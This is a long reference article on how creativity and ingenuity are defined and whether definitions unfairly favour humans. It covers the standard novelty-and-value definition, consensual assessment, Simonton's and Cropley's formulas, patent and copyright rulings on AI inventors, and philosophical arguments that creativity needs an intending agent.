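# Comparing human and machine creativity without assuming that only humans can have it

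## What creativity and ingenuity mean, and how a definition can favour humans

Most people who study creativity define it as the capacity to produce things that are both new and worth having, such as a poem, a theory, a recipe or a tool. For most of the subject's history, the creators being studied were people, or occasionally gods. Biologists have since described animals that behave inventively, and computer programs now produce pictures, texts and proofs that many people call creative. Whether these animals and programs are creative depends partly on what they do and partly on what the word means, and much of the disagreement is about the meaning.

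"Creative" can describe people, processes and products, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out, and a product can be just an idea in someone's head. Most definitions start from the product and count a person or process as creative to the extent that it yields creative products.

### New and valuable

Psychologists mostly define something as creative if it is both new and valuable. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called these two conditions originality and effectiveness in their 2012 article *The Standard Definition of Creativity*. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random string of letters may well be new. Kant made this point in 1790 when he wrote that there can be "original nonsense". Nor is it enough for something to be valuable, since a photocopy of a good map is useful but not creative.

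Some philosophers deny that a creative product must be valuable, usually citing immoral examples. An accountant can find creative ways to cheat investors, and the standard case in the literature is creative torture. Paisley Livingston replies that a creative product need only be an effective means to its intended end, whether or not that end is moral. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think even this requirement is too strict. They imagine an elaborate torture device that defeats its purpose by killing its victims at once, and they still consider it creative. Whoever is right about torture, Livingston's criterion has a practical advantage for comparing different kinds of mind, because an observer can check whether a bent wire got food out of a tube without first judging the value of the result.

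In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) adds surprise as a third condition, so a creative idea or artefact has to be "new, surprising, and valuable". The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2021) does much the same, arguing that "novelty" conflates originality and surprise. Boden also thinks we should ask how creative an idea is, and in which way, rather than whether it is creative.

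"New" also needs a reference point. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus independently, and both get credit even though one of them came second. Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the thought first, but it is new to her. Boden calls this psychological creativity, or P-creativity, and reserves historical creativity, or H-creativity, for ideas that nobody has had before. P-creativity is the more basic of the two, since any idea that is new in history is also new to whoever produced it.

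Boden adds that if an adult had been discussing the topic with the girl and had mentioned one or two of the key ideas, we might not give her the credit. So whether an idea is new to its producer depends on what the producer had already encountered, and we cannot tell that from the finished sentence.

### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists did this when they drew Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor and a well-known lover of newts, with a newt's crest and tail. The joke works because the reader can find a link between the two ideas. Without such a link, the ideas would only sit side by side, like marbles shaken in a bag.

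The rest of Boden's scheme depends on the idea of a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking (chess, the sonnet, a branch of chemistry) that permits some thoughts and rules out others. Exploratory creativity means finding something that the space already allowed. Boden compares it to a driver leaving the motorway for a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. Transformational creativity means changing the space itself, so that people can think what they could not think before. The rules of the limerick exclude blank verse, for example, but a poet who wants a new sort of limerick might borrow from it. Schoenberg did something similar on a larger scale when he gave up the convention that a piece returns to its starting key at the end.

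The line between exploring and transforming is less clear than these examples suggest. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, who turned Boden's ideas into a formal framework, noted in 2006 that Boden never explains how to define the constraints of a space or what separates exploring it from transforming it. *An Observer-Oriented Theory of Creativity and the Creative Process* (2019) starts from the same criticism. An unrhymed limerick transforms the space of limericks but only explores the space of short comic verse. Anyone who claims that a system only ever explores should therefore specify the space.

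### Invention, problem-solving and ingenuity

In ordinary speech, creativity, invention and problem-solving overlap, and Simonton (2015) deliberately counts discoveries, inventions, solutions and even newly found problems as creative ideas. An invention is a device or method that did not exist before, and the US Patent Office protects it only if it is new, useful and not obvious. Simonton adapted those tests into a definition of creativity in general, which the online psychology textbook Noba describes as probably the best available. But a sonnet can be creative without being an invention, and Charles Goodyear's vulcanised rubber was an invention even though he discovered it by chance.

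Much problem-solving involves no creativity. Long division, for example, solves a problem by a method that guarantees the answer. Creative work also often begins without a definite problem. In *What is Creativity?*, the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann contrasts tasks with a concrete goal, such as winning a game of Go, with open-ended ones such as making an artwork, where the artist often revises the goal along the way. People may call success at either "creative", but Hertzmann says the two are different.

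Creativity and ingenuity overlap in problems that have a definite goal but where the obvious routes to it fail. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how people faced with such a problem get stuck on obvious but inadequate approaches, a state psychologists call an impasse. From here on, ingenuity means reliably getting past an impasse by finding a workable way to the goal when the ways already known to the system fail. This working definition was made up for this reference and is not based on any research tradition.

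Someone with a bottle of wine and no corkscrew shows ingenuity if she drives a long screw into the cork and pulls it out with pliers, provided the trick is new to her and she tends to solve problems like this. If her father taught her the trick, she is using a method she already knew, and if she instead drops the bottle and the neck happens to break off cleanly, she is just lucky. It does not matter that thousands of people have opened bottles this way before, because the trick needs to be new to her, not to everyone.

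Ingenuity, in this sense, does not require consciousness. A system has a goal if it works towards some outcome and an observer can tell success from failure. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) similarly uses "agent" for any goal-directed system. Ingenuity defined this way covers only part of creativity, since it excludes the work of a composer with no problem to solve.

### The paint on the canvas

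The best-known objection to the standard definition, published by the philosopher Berys Gaut in 2010, also concerns luck. In his example, someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. The result is new and valuable, so it seems to satisfy the standard definition. Gaut concludes that the walker was not creative, because "the painting was purely the product of luck".

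Many theorists add a third condition to novelty and value, but they disagree about what it should be. Boden adds surprise. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner requires that the creator did not copy the idea and did not fully foresee it. Others propose curiosity or imagination, and Gaut proposes "flair", a bundle of several capacities. Philosophers most often defend an intentional agency condition, which requires a creator to act on goals that it represents and wants. They usually take this to mean that it represents and wants them consciously.

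The spill does not settle the choice among these, because it differs from ordinary painting in two ways. The walker did not mean to paint anything and could not do it again. A theorist who thinks creativity requires intention will deny that the walker was creative, and so will one who thinks it requires reliability. Separating the two views would take a system that reliably produces fine, original canvases without intending anything. A defender of the standard definition can also say that the canvas is creative and the walker is not, although that weakens the link between creative products and creative people. The case is not an argument against luck as such, and Helliwell notes in *Can AI create with flair?* that Gaut allows luck some part in a creative process.

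### Three ways to favour humans

A third condition in a definition of creativity always excludes something, and sometimes it excludes everything except people. The definition can do this by naming humans, by requiring something only humans are known to have, or by setting its standard by what humans do.

A definition favours humans most bluntly when it names them. Among the common reasons for denying creativity to computers, Boden lists the idea that a work of art expresses human experience or passes between human beings, "so machines simply don't count". No machine could meet that condition whatever it did, and neither could a chimpanzee. Boden's own account of historical novelty has a milder form of the same problem, since an H-creative idea must arise for the first time in "human history". Removing the word "human" would leave the distinction between personal and historical novelty intact.

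The intentional agency condition does not mention humans, so it is harder to tell whether it favours them. If "intentional" means "conscious", people are the only creators who uncontroversially meet it. Pearson and colleagues observe that the standard definition covers any producer of new and valuable things, whatever the process, and that adding the condition makes it "markedly anthropocentric". That may be so, but a definition can exclude a group without being biased against it. Zoologists define mammals partly by milk, for example, which excludes birds for a reason unrelated to prejudice. It matters whether there is a reason for the requirement apart from the exclusion. It also matters that the exclusion depends on facts, since a crow or a program that turned out to have conscious goals would meet the condition.

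Calibration is the least visible way a definition can favour humans, because a definition can include non-humans and still measure them against people. Wiggins defined creativity as the performance of tasks that we would call creative if a human performed them. Machines can meet that definition, but it doesn't clearly settle whether a feat with no human counterpart, such as a whale's new song, is creative. Hertzmann explicitly uses humans as the standard, holding that to call an AI system creative is to say that it is creative in some way similar to humans. Creativity tests that score answers by comparing them with other people's answers have the same bias.

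A definition can avoid comparison with human behaviour and still rely on human judges. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) adopts Simon Colton and Wiggins's description of the field as building systems whose behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". The observers need not look for human-like behaviour, but in practice they are people. The standard definition has the same weakness, since somebody has to judge value, and Boden notes that such judgements vary between cultures and change within a few decades. Dorin and Korb (2009) tried to avoid this problem with a definition that does not depend on perceived value. A simpler remedy is to ask whether the thing works for its maker's purposes. For a painter, this may be nearly the same as asking whether the work is valuable, but something a crow makes can work for the crow whether or not people value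 it.

### What a definition is for

Whether any of this counts against a definition depends on its author's purpose. In his practical guide *Definition*, David Hitchcock distinguishes between reporting how people use a word, stipulating how readers should understand it in some context, and using a definition to advocate a position.

A definition that reports what a word means can be tested against how people use the word. Defining a house as a building for a single family fails this test, because people call duplexes houses too. Gaut's spilled paint example is evidence of the same kind, since it appeals to what we would and would not call creative. If someone claims that "creative" already means "made by a conscious agent", the growing habit of calling AI systems creative is evidence against the claim, though it does not refute it outright. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a person sees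 an electricity sub-station built to look like a house and calls it a house. The person is using the word in its usual sense but is wrong about the building. A sceptic could say that people who call a chatbot creative are likewise using the word in its usual sense but are wrong about the chatbot.

A stipulated definition is neither true nor false. Its author needs a good reason for it, the standing to make it, and enough precision for the purpose, as when a statistical agency defines "unemployed" for its survey. A psychologist may stipulate that "creativity" in a given study covers only human ideas, but may not then conclude from the study that machines lack creativity. The working definition of ingenuity above is also stipulated, so it can differ from a dictionary's without being wrong, but showing that it is too vague to test would be a serious objection.

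Proposing a better meaning for a word falls between reporting how people use it and stipulating a new meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes this kind of definition, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. It respects some central uses of a word and departs from others to serve a purpose. A mismatch with ordinary speech doesn't by itself count against an explication, but failing to serve its purpose does. If the proposal takes a side on a disputed matter, as defining marriage as a union between a man and a woman does, it needs the same supporting argument as the position itself. A sentence can do more than one of these things at once, and the debate about machines tends to go wrong when an author introduces "creativity requires a conscious creator" as a stipulation, for which nobody demands evidence, and later treats it as a finding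 about computers.

Four views of creativity dominate the debate. On the product view, only the result counts, whatever produced it. Under the intentional agency condition, something is creative only if an agent meant to bring it about. A third view, held by Pearson and colleagues among others, is that creativity is an ability, a functional organisation that lets a system repeatedly produce new and valuable things, and not by luck. On this view, any system could in principle be creative. The fourth view is that scientists should drop the word and study narrower things, such as how readily an animal changes its behaviour or approaches an unfamiliar object.

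## The view that only the result counts

The product view judges creativity by the result alone. This is practical because readers can examine a poem but not the thinking behind it, which even the poet may misremember. It also lets researchers give a person, a crow and a program the same test. But somebody still has to decide what is new and valuable. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed a way to do this, which researchers have since used in hundreds of studies.

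### Letting judges decide

Amabile wanted to know how rewards, surveillance and the prospect of criticism affect ordinary people's creativity. Most tests at the time used pencil and paper and brought out differences between individuals. Amabile and Pillemer (2012) explain in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* that an experiment on social conditions needs a measure that those differences affect as little as possible. Amabile therefore had participants make something simple and asked people who knew the field to rate it. In an early experiment, students who expected art experts to evaluate their paper collages generally made less creative ones.

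*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) gives two definitions of creativity for the method, which is called the consensual assessment technique. The conceptual definition is that a creative product is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task, one with no set procedure for solving it. The operational definition, the one researchers apply, is that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers, people familiar with that kind of product, independently agree that it is.

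In a typical study, participants get cardboard, glue, coloured paper and about fifteen minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly". Ten or so judges, often artists, then rate how creative each collage is. They use their own idea of creativity, without criteria from the researchers, and don't confer. They compare the collages with one another rather than with great art, and each judge sees them in a different random order because a shared order could itself produce agreement. Judges usually know little about the makers beyond, say, that they were undergraduates. They also rate technical quality and, where it matters, visual appeal, so the researchers can check that they aren't just calling a collage creative because they like it or think it well made.

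Judges using this technique have agreed in their ratings of collages, haiku, stories and computer programs. Hennessey and a colleague also found high agreement among teachers rating children's work in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea. Hennessey and colleagues hold that if suitable judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, researchers must accept that it is.

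The usual measure of agreement among judges is weak support for that claim. If *n* judges rate the products and the average correlation between any two of them is *r*, the panel's reliability is *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), and researchers usually accept 0.70 or more. But reliability rises with the number of judges. Ten judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.2 reach 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71, so a panel can pass even though any two members disagree a good deal. Agreement can also come from a shared bias. In one study, judges gave higher ratings when they had been told the makers' ages, even if the ages were false.

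It is also unclear who counts as a suitable judge. Mark Runco and colleagues asked college students to make three sculptures each. The students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity between the pieces, but three professional artists did not. Hennessey and colleagues recommend judges whose expertise matches or exceeds the makers', but the artists' expertise already far exceeded the students'. Taken literally, the recommendation also leaves nobody to judge a person or program that is better than everyone else.

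Still, judges may lose less than expected by looking only at the result. In 1994 Hennessey had one group of students rate geometric designs drawn on a computer, while another group watched replays of the designs taking shape and rated the process. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly. Hennessey got similar results with four drawings from a film of Picasso at work, which none of the students in a pretest had recognised as Picasso's. However, the students who rated the process saw lines appearing on a screen, not the artist's thoughts, so the finding doesn't undermine the view that creativity depends on what the artist intended.

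Neither of Amabile's definitions mentions humans. In 2020 Amabile applied much the same idea to computers, defining AI creativity as the production of highly novel yet appropriate outputs by autonomous machines.

### Putting numbers on it

A panel of judges can rank products without anyone knowing what the judges are responding to. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, tries to specify what makes a product creative by multiplying its scores for novelty, usefulness and surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A product that scores zero on any one of these therefore scores zero overall. If we added the scores instead, a reinvented wheel would count as very creative because it is so useful, and so would an aeroplane made of cinder blocks because it is so original.

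Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, writes the formula as

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

Here p is the idea's initial probability, or how readily it comes to the creator. An idea that comes at once has a p of 1. The variable u is the idea's eventual usefulness, and v is how much the creator knew about that usefulness beforehand. So 1 − p stands for originality and 1 − v for surprise.

Suppose an engineer thinks of an unlikely design (p = 0.2) and has a hunch that it will work (v = 0.5). It turns out to meet most of the requirements (u = 0.8), so its creativity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. The score would double to 0.64 if she had no idea whether the design would work (v = 0), and fall to zero if she knew it would (v = 1). If the formula included only novelty and usefulness, the design would score 0.64 in all three cases. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has an instrument for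 measuring v, and Simonton says he chose the scale for convenience.

The formula fits the product view awkwardly, because p and v describe the creator's state of mind. In the 1870s two inventors in California's gold fields, Hesse and Pelton, independently came up with the same water wheel. For Hesse it was a fairly obvious extension of an earlier device, and he didn't bother to apply for a patent. Pelton had a different starting point and got the idea from a chance splash of water. Although the wheels were indistinguishable, Simonton scores Pelton's as more creative because the idea surprised Pelton more than it surprised Hesse.

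A product theorist who wants to keep the formula can take the values from outsiders instead. Simonton allows for this, noting that patent examiners don't rely on an applicant's claim that an invention is new. Outsiders would give the two wheels the same score. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) make outside judgment easier by reworking the formula to multiply an idea's usefulness by how much people learn from it. They estimate the learning by comparing how useful the idea seemed before and after people tried it, and outside observers could make both assessments.

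### Cropley's ceiling for language models

In November 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, used a similar formula to argue that language models can never be very creative. *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) describes the argument, which starts from the standard definition of creativity. A product's creativity C is its effectiveness E multiplied by its novelty N, where E and N are each between 0 and 1.

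A language model writes by estimating how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. After "The cat sat on the…", "mat" is effective because it fits, but it is also the least novel choice because everyone expects it. "Red wrench" would be novel but probably nonsense. Cropley concludes that for a language model, effectiveness goes up with probability and novelty goes down with it, and he models this by setting N = 1 − E. That gives

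C = E × (1 − E)

A word with an effectiveness of 0.9 then scores 0.09, and so does a word with an effectiveness of 0.1. The highest possible score is 0.25, at an effectiveness of 0.5, because E(1 − E) equals 0.25 − (E − 0.5)² and a square is never negative. If we take a word's effectiveness to be its probability p, the expression becomes p(1 − p), which has the same peak.

Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional creativity. According to a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he expects a language model to "always produce something average" unless its design changes. The algebra behind this ceiling is correct, although the consultant Iliya Rybchin told Live Science, in *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, that the ceiling was a mathematical error. The flaw is the assumption that a word can be effective only by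 being expected.

Simonton's formula, (1 − p) · u · (1 − v), becomes p(1 − p) if we set v to zero and replace u with p. That replacement assumes that usefulness and probability are the same number, and the ceiling appears only under this assumption. Simonton keeps the two separate, so an idea that is both improbable and useful can score close to 1. Simonton thinks they go together in one situation, when a rational creator already knows what will work, but then v is 1 and creativity is zero. The assumption therefore describes routine expertise rather than an attempt to find something new.

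In ordinary writing, the unexpected word is often the effective one. In a story about a family searching for a lost will, "The cat sat on the will" is a better sentence than "The cat sat on the mat". Cropley could reply that a good model that had read the whole story would give "will" a higher probability, so the word would no longer be novel. But it would be less novel only to the model. A reader might still be surprised, and the product view goes by the reader's judgement.

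The assumption that effectiveness equals probability works less well for whole texts. If each word in a hundred-word passage had a probability of one half when the model chose it, the whole passage has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Under the assumption, that makes the passage practically worthless, along with almost any other passage of that length, including a correct mathematical proof. We could score each word separately, but a proof's effectiveness doesn't come from the effectiveness of its individual words.

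The same assumption would also limit people's scores. A novelist is more likely to write some words than others, so each word she writes had some probability p before she chose it. If its effectiveness were p and its novelty 1 − p, she could never score above 0.25 either. Cropley avoids this limit for human creators by letting their work be both highly novel and highly effective. According to Dolan, the calculation works for language models because we can inspect their probabilities but not the workings of the brain. That explains why p is easier to calculate for a model, but not why p should measure effectiveness in a model's work and not in a novelist's.

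Dolan notes that even the figure of 0.25 depends on a simplification, because Cropley makes novelty fall in a straight line as effectiveness rises. Information theorists usually measure how surprising an event is by the negative logarithm of its probability. If we measure novelty this way, the best trade-off comes at a probability of about 0.37 rather than 0.5, and the scale no longer runs from 0 to 1.

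Some evidence also suggests that a story's novelty differs from the improbability of its words. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely words. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature while keeping the model and story prompt fixed, and found that it correlated only weakly with novelty. They tested a single model on a single task, but if Cropley's assumption were right, the correlation should have been strong. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* also points out that people usually build language models into larger systems. If such a system generates many candidates and keeps the ones that pass a test, the effectiveness of those it keeps depends on the test, not on how probable their words were.

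Cropley also cites studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentile of human work. A product theorist should take this evidence seriously, but it covers only particular systems, and a better system could rank higher. Models trained to predict text may well tend towards the expected, but that tendency does not prevent them from producing original work.

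### How the law treats inventions and inventors

Patent law applies the product view to inventions but not to inventors. An invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field, whether or not it was obvious to the inventor. Courts used to consider the inventor's mind as well. In *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices*, a 1941 case about a cigar lighter for cars, the Supreme Court wrote that a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius". Congress got rid of that test in 1952. Under section 103 of the patent statute, "patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made". An invention can therefore qualify whether it came from a flash of genius, years of trial and error, or an accident.

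However, the inventor has to be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by applying for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. A US federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that the word means a human being, partly because the Act also uses "himself or herself" for inventors. The judges said they did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention.

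The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. It held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced. The judges left open whether the law should protect inventions that machines make on their own. They said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

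Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing a program he called the Creativity Machine as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges pointed out that under the Act an author can own property, sign a transfer and leave the copyright to heirs, and that copyright normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus seventy years. These provisions make little sense for a machine, but they have nothing to do with whether the picture was new or good.

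We can learn little from these rulings about whether machines can be creative, because the judges were interpreting statutes whose drafters had people in mind. A product theorist can accept all the rulings and still think that Thaler's food container was as inventive as it would have been if he had designed it himself.

Ownership does not fully explain the rule for patents, though. A company can own a US patent but cannot be named as the inventor, because an inventor must have conceived the invention. In patent law, conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. This is a condition on the process, specifically on what went on in somebody's mind.

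The US Patent and Trademark Office has changed how it applies this condition when inventors use AI. Its February 2024 guidance relied on a test for joint inventors. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the test required an inventor to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, and to do more than explain what was already well known. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and replaced it with *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), which applies the same legal standard to every invention, whether or not AI was involved. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools and, according to the law firm Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025), compares them to laboratory equipment.

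The guidance does not bind the courts. According to 蕃新聞's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody, judges had not yet ruled on this approach by November 2026. The firm advises that if a researcher gives an AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet specific conditions, those instructions can help show that the system was only carrying out her idea. If she just asks it to find possible treatments in all the available cancer data, she will need to show that she did some creative selection or testing afterwards. Two laboratories could therefore arrive at the same treatment in these two ways, and only one of them might get a valid patent.

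Copyright law departs from the product view in another way. A patent requires something close to Boden's historical novelty, since an inventor cannot patent what others have already made public, but copyright requires only that the author did not copy. In 1936 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", and by some magic composed it anew, would be its author. Someone who copied it from a book would not be, even though the two texts would be identical.

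### Lucky results

Gaut's spilled paint is the standard objection to the product view, and the standard reply is that the canvas is creative although the walker is not. Patent law similarly separates the question of whether an invention is good from the question of who invented it. The reply also fits the large part luck has played in the history of science. Simonton cites an analysis in which about a quarter of scientific discoveries depended on chance in some significant way. Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday to find that a mould had contaminated one of his bacterial cultures and was killing the bacteria around it. He had no reason to expect the mould to be useful and would never have added it deliberately, but a definition of creativity that excluded the discovery of penicillin would be strange.

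Simonton's formula works well for Fleming, whose discovery scores close to 1 because p and v were both zero and u was very high. But the spilled painting also seems to score close to 1, because the walker would never have thought of it and had no idea that it would turn out beautiful. The formula rules out some kinds of luck, but not the kind that worried Gaut. For example, a gambler who impulsively bets on his birth year and wins scores zero, because the number was the first that came to mind.

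Fleming, unlike the walker, noticed what he had. Simonton says most bacteriologists of the time would have sterilised the dish without a second thought. A walker who saw that the canvas was good and decided to keep it would also deserve some credit. But a product theorist can't easily use this reply, because the noticing happens in a person and leaves no trace on the canvas.

The spill isn't creative by Amabile's conceptual definition, because the canvas is not a response to any task. But judges who saw only the canvas might well agree that it was creative, which would make it creative by her operational definition. A product theorist could exclude the spill without bringing in conscious intention by requiring that a creative product be a response to a task. The judges would then need to know something about where the canvas came from.

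A better reply is to look at more results. If the walker knocked over the paints another twenty times, judges who didn't know how the canvases were made would probably see one fine painting and twenty messes. A good painter would produce fine paintings much more often. Looking at more results exposes luck without asking what the maker intended, and it works equally well for a person or a program. But it shifts attention from the product to the maker by treating a run of good results as a sign of ability, which a strict product theorist may not want to do.

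More results also aren't always available. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but few people think *Wuthering Heights* was a fluke. Unlike one good splash of paint, one good novel is strong evidence against luck, because a novel involves thousands of choices that could have gone wrong.

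## The view that creativity needs an intending agent

Many philosophers hold that something is creative only if somebody meant to make it, so a long run of good results would not satisfy them. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes (2018), in *Attributing Creativity*, agree that a creative product must be new and valuable but add that it must come about in the right kind of way. They list six proposals for what that way is and prefer the one that gives the maker's agency a real part in the process. In its simplest form, the proposal is that something is creative only if it is "the non-accidental result of agency".

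The intentional agency condition holds that creativity needs an intending agent. Paul and Stokes state it without mentioning consciousness, but Pearson and colleagues report that theorists generally have conscious goals in mind. A chess program has a goal in some sense, so it might meet the condition if the goal need not be conscious. If the goal must be conscious, nobody knows how to show that the program meets the condition.

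### The argument from accidents

The best-known argument for the condition starts from Gaut's spilled paint:

1. The walker who knocks over the paints produces something new and valuable.
2. The walker is not creative.
3. What the walker lacks is an intention to produce the painting.
4. So creativity requires intention.

Most people accept the first two premises. The third is weaker, because the walker also couldn't do it again. Helliwell points out that Gaut himself asks only for "a relevant purpose" here and does not mention intention.

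A result can be neither accidental nor intended. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Lindsay Brainard (2025) gives the example of houseplants, which grow towards a window neither by accident nor intentionally. Brainard uses the example against machine creativity, since ChatGPT's answer to a prompt may also be neither. But the example also weakens the argument from accidents, because we can exclude the spill by requiring only that the result was not an accident, and a houseplant can meet that requirement without intention.

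Paul and Stokes avoid this problem with a thought experiment about a world whose inhabitants produce things as beautiful and useful as ours purely by instinct. These things are not accidents, yet Paul and Stokes think there would be no creativity in that world. However, they also describe the inhabitants as "hardwired", which suggests fixed routines, and that alone might lead us to deny that the inhabitants are creative. If the inhabitants instead met a disease nobody had seen before, instinctively made a drug for it, and then did the same for the next disease, it would be much less obvious that they were not creative.

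Accidents play a part in human creativity too. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2021) argue that researchers have neglected them, and that new ideas emerge when accidents in the outside world interact with the thinker's psychology. Gaut can accept this, because he calls serendipity "the skilful use of chance, not pure luck". On his view, it is enough that Fleming set out to learn what the mould was doing once it was in the dish, even if he never intended it to get there.

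### The argument from praise

Paul and Stokes also argue from what we do when we call someone creative:

1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they did.
3. Only an agent who acts intentionally is responsible in this way.
4. So only an agent who acts intentionally is creative.

They support this with examples that sound like nonsense, such as "That sunset is creative" and "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it".

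Brainard takes two accounts of responsibility from other philosophers and applies them to a sonnet about cheese that ChatGPT wrote in May 2023. On Gary Watson's account, an action is attributable to someone if it shows what they stand for. The sonnet is full of enthusiasm for cheese, but Brainard doubts that it shows ChatGPT to be committed to cheese or to anything else. Susan Wolf's account is more demanding, because it holds that an artist earns our praise only if he can see in the work what we see in it. Wolf thinks we should judge El Greco differently if we learned that astigmatism had kept him from seeing how elongated his figures were, even though he would still have painted them intentionally. ChatGPT doesn't meet Wolf's condition, since it has never tasted cheese and so can't see in the sonnet what we see.

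The problem with the argument is that "praise" can mean two things. It can mean speaking well of someone, as we do for their beauty or perfect pitch without holding them responsible for either, and in that sense the second premise is false. The premise is plausible if praise means giving credit for an achievement, but then it is no longer obvious that calling something creative is always praise. Pearson and colleagues think it expresses approval of whatever tends to produce good new things, and that this approval usually becomes praise when the maker is a person. Adrian Currie and Derek Turner, in *Creativity Without Agency* (2023), drop the link with praise, so they can count evolution as creative.

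Wolf's account also uses people as the standard, reserving praise and blame for those who perceive and understand things as people do, and at least as well. A crow would fail however inventive it was, because it doesn't perceive and understand the world as we do. That may be reasonable as an account of whom to praise, but as a test of creativity it excludes other species regardless of what they do.

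### The argument from justification

Paul and Stokes' third argument concerns how people defend their judgements. Maggie points to Jackson Pollock's *White Light* and calls it creative, and Phil asks why. Maggie might mention how new the painting looked at the time, but Paul and Stokes think she is more likely to describe how Pollock worked. He laid the canvas on the floor, dripped and threw paint onto it, and wanted the result to express the gestures that made it. The argument runs:

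1. When people who understand the word justify calling a work creative, they cite how the artist made it, including the artist's aims and decisions.
2. The reasons people properly give for a judgement show what they are judging.
3. So to call a work creative is partly to judge that an agent made it in the right way.

On this view, "the painting is creative" is short for "the painting came from a creative process", even when the speaker is thinking only about the painting.

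But a reason can be evidence for something without being part of it. A doctor may cite a fever to justify a diagnosis of flu, although people can have flu without a fever. Similarly, Pearson and colleagues treat intentions as good evidence that the artist has a creative ability, but think we could also learn about that ability in other ways.

Some of what Maggie might say about Pollock doesn't concern his intentions. He claimed to go into a kind of trance while painting, and he left footprints and cigarette butts in the paint without noticing. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that process matters than to the claim that intention does. Paul and Stokes partly allow for this by saying that readers who favour another process condition can substitute it for theirs. They think that their arguments together make a strong case, but that no single one is conclusive.

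### How people actually judge

These arguments rely heavily on what sounds right to philosophers, so what other people say is also relevant. Pearson and colleagues counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appears in Google's collection of books and in online news up to 2022, compared with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". In books, the use of "creative AI" rises sharply from about 2017. They acknowledge that some writers who used the phrase may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also name a type of software, as "creative writing" names a type of course, so the counts are weak evidence about what people believe.

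An online survey by the philosopher Caterina Moruzzi, reported in *Creative Agents* (2023), bears more directly on the question. In July 2021, 161 people read two short scenarios, one about painting a picture and one about discovering a vaccine. Moruzzi varied whether a human, an AI system or a team of both did the work. Respondents then rated how much agency and creativity each had shown and how far each deserved to be called the author.

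Respondents who saw more agency also tended to see more creativity. Overall, respondents rated the AI systems significantly lower than humans on both agency and creativity, for the painting as well as the vaccine. When they explained their ratings of the teams of humans and AI, most described the AI as a "tool" that the human was using.

The survey supports Paul and Stokes' claim that people connect creativity with agency. But as Pearson and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that people first decide whether something is an agent and then whether it is creative. Someone with a low opinion of machines might rate them low on everything. A correlation also can't show that agency is necessary for creativity. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a person can be heavy without being tall. Moruzzi carried out the survey before chatbots became popular, and thinks people might answer differently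 now.

### Flair

Gaut's own version of the agency view requires flair, which has four parts. Gaut uses each part to exclude something that he thinks isn't creative:

| What flair requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | The spilled paint |
| Some understanding or skill | Mechanically trying every combination |
| Judgement in applying any rules | Painting by numbers |
| An ability to evaluate the work | A chimpanzee that keeps adding paint until its trainer takes the picture away |

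Helliwell argues that an AI system can meet all four requirements, provided that skill can substitute for understanding. An image generator may start from random noise, but its training shapes the picture, so the result is not pure luck. Gaut describes a skill as an accomplishment that one can learn and practise and that not everyone has, and Helliwell thinks some image generators have skills in this sense. They also don't just follow a programmer's rules, because their behaviour comes from training.

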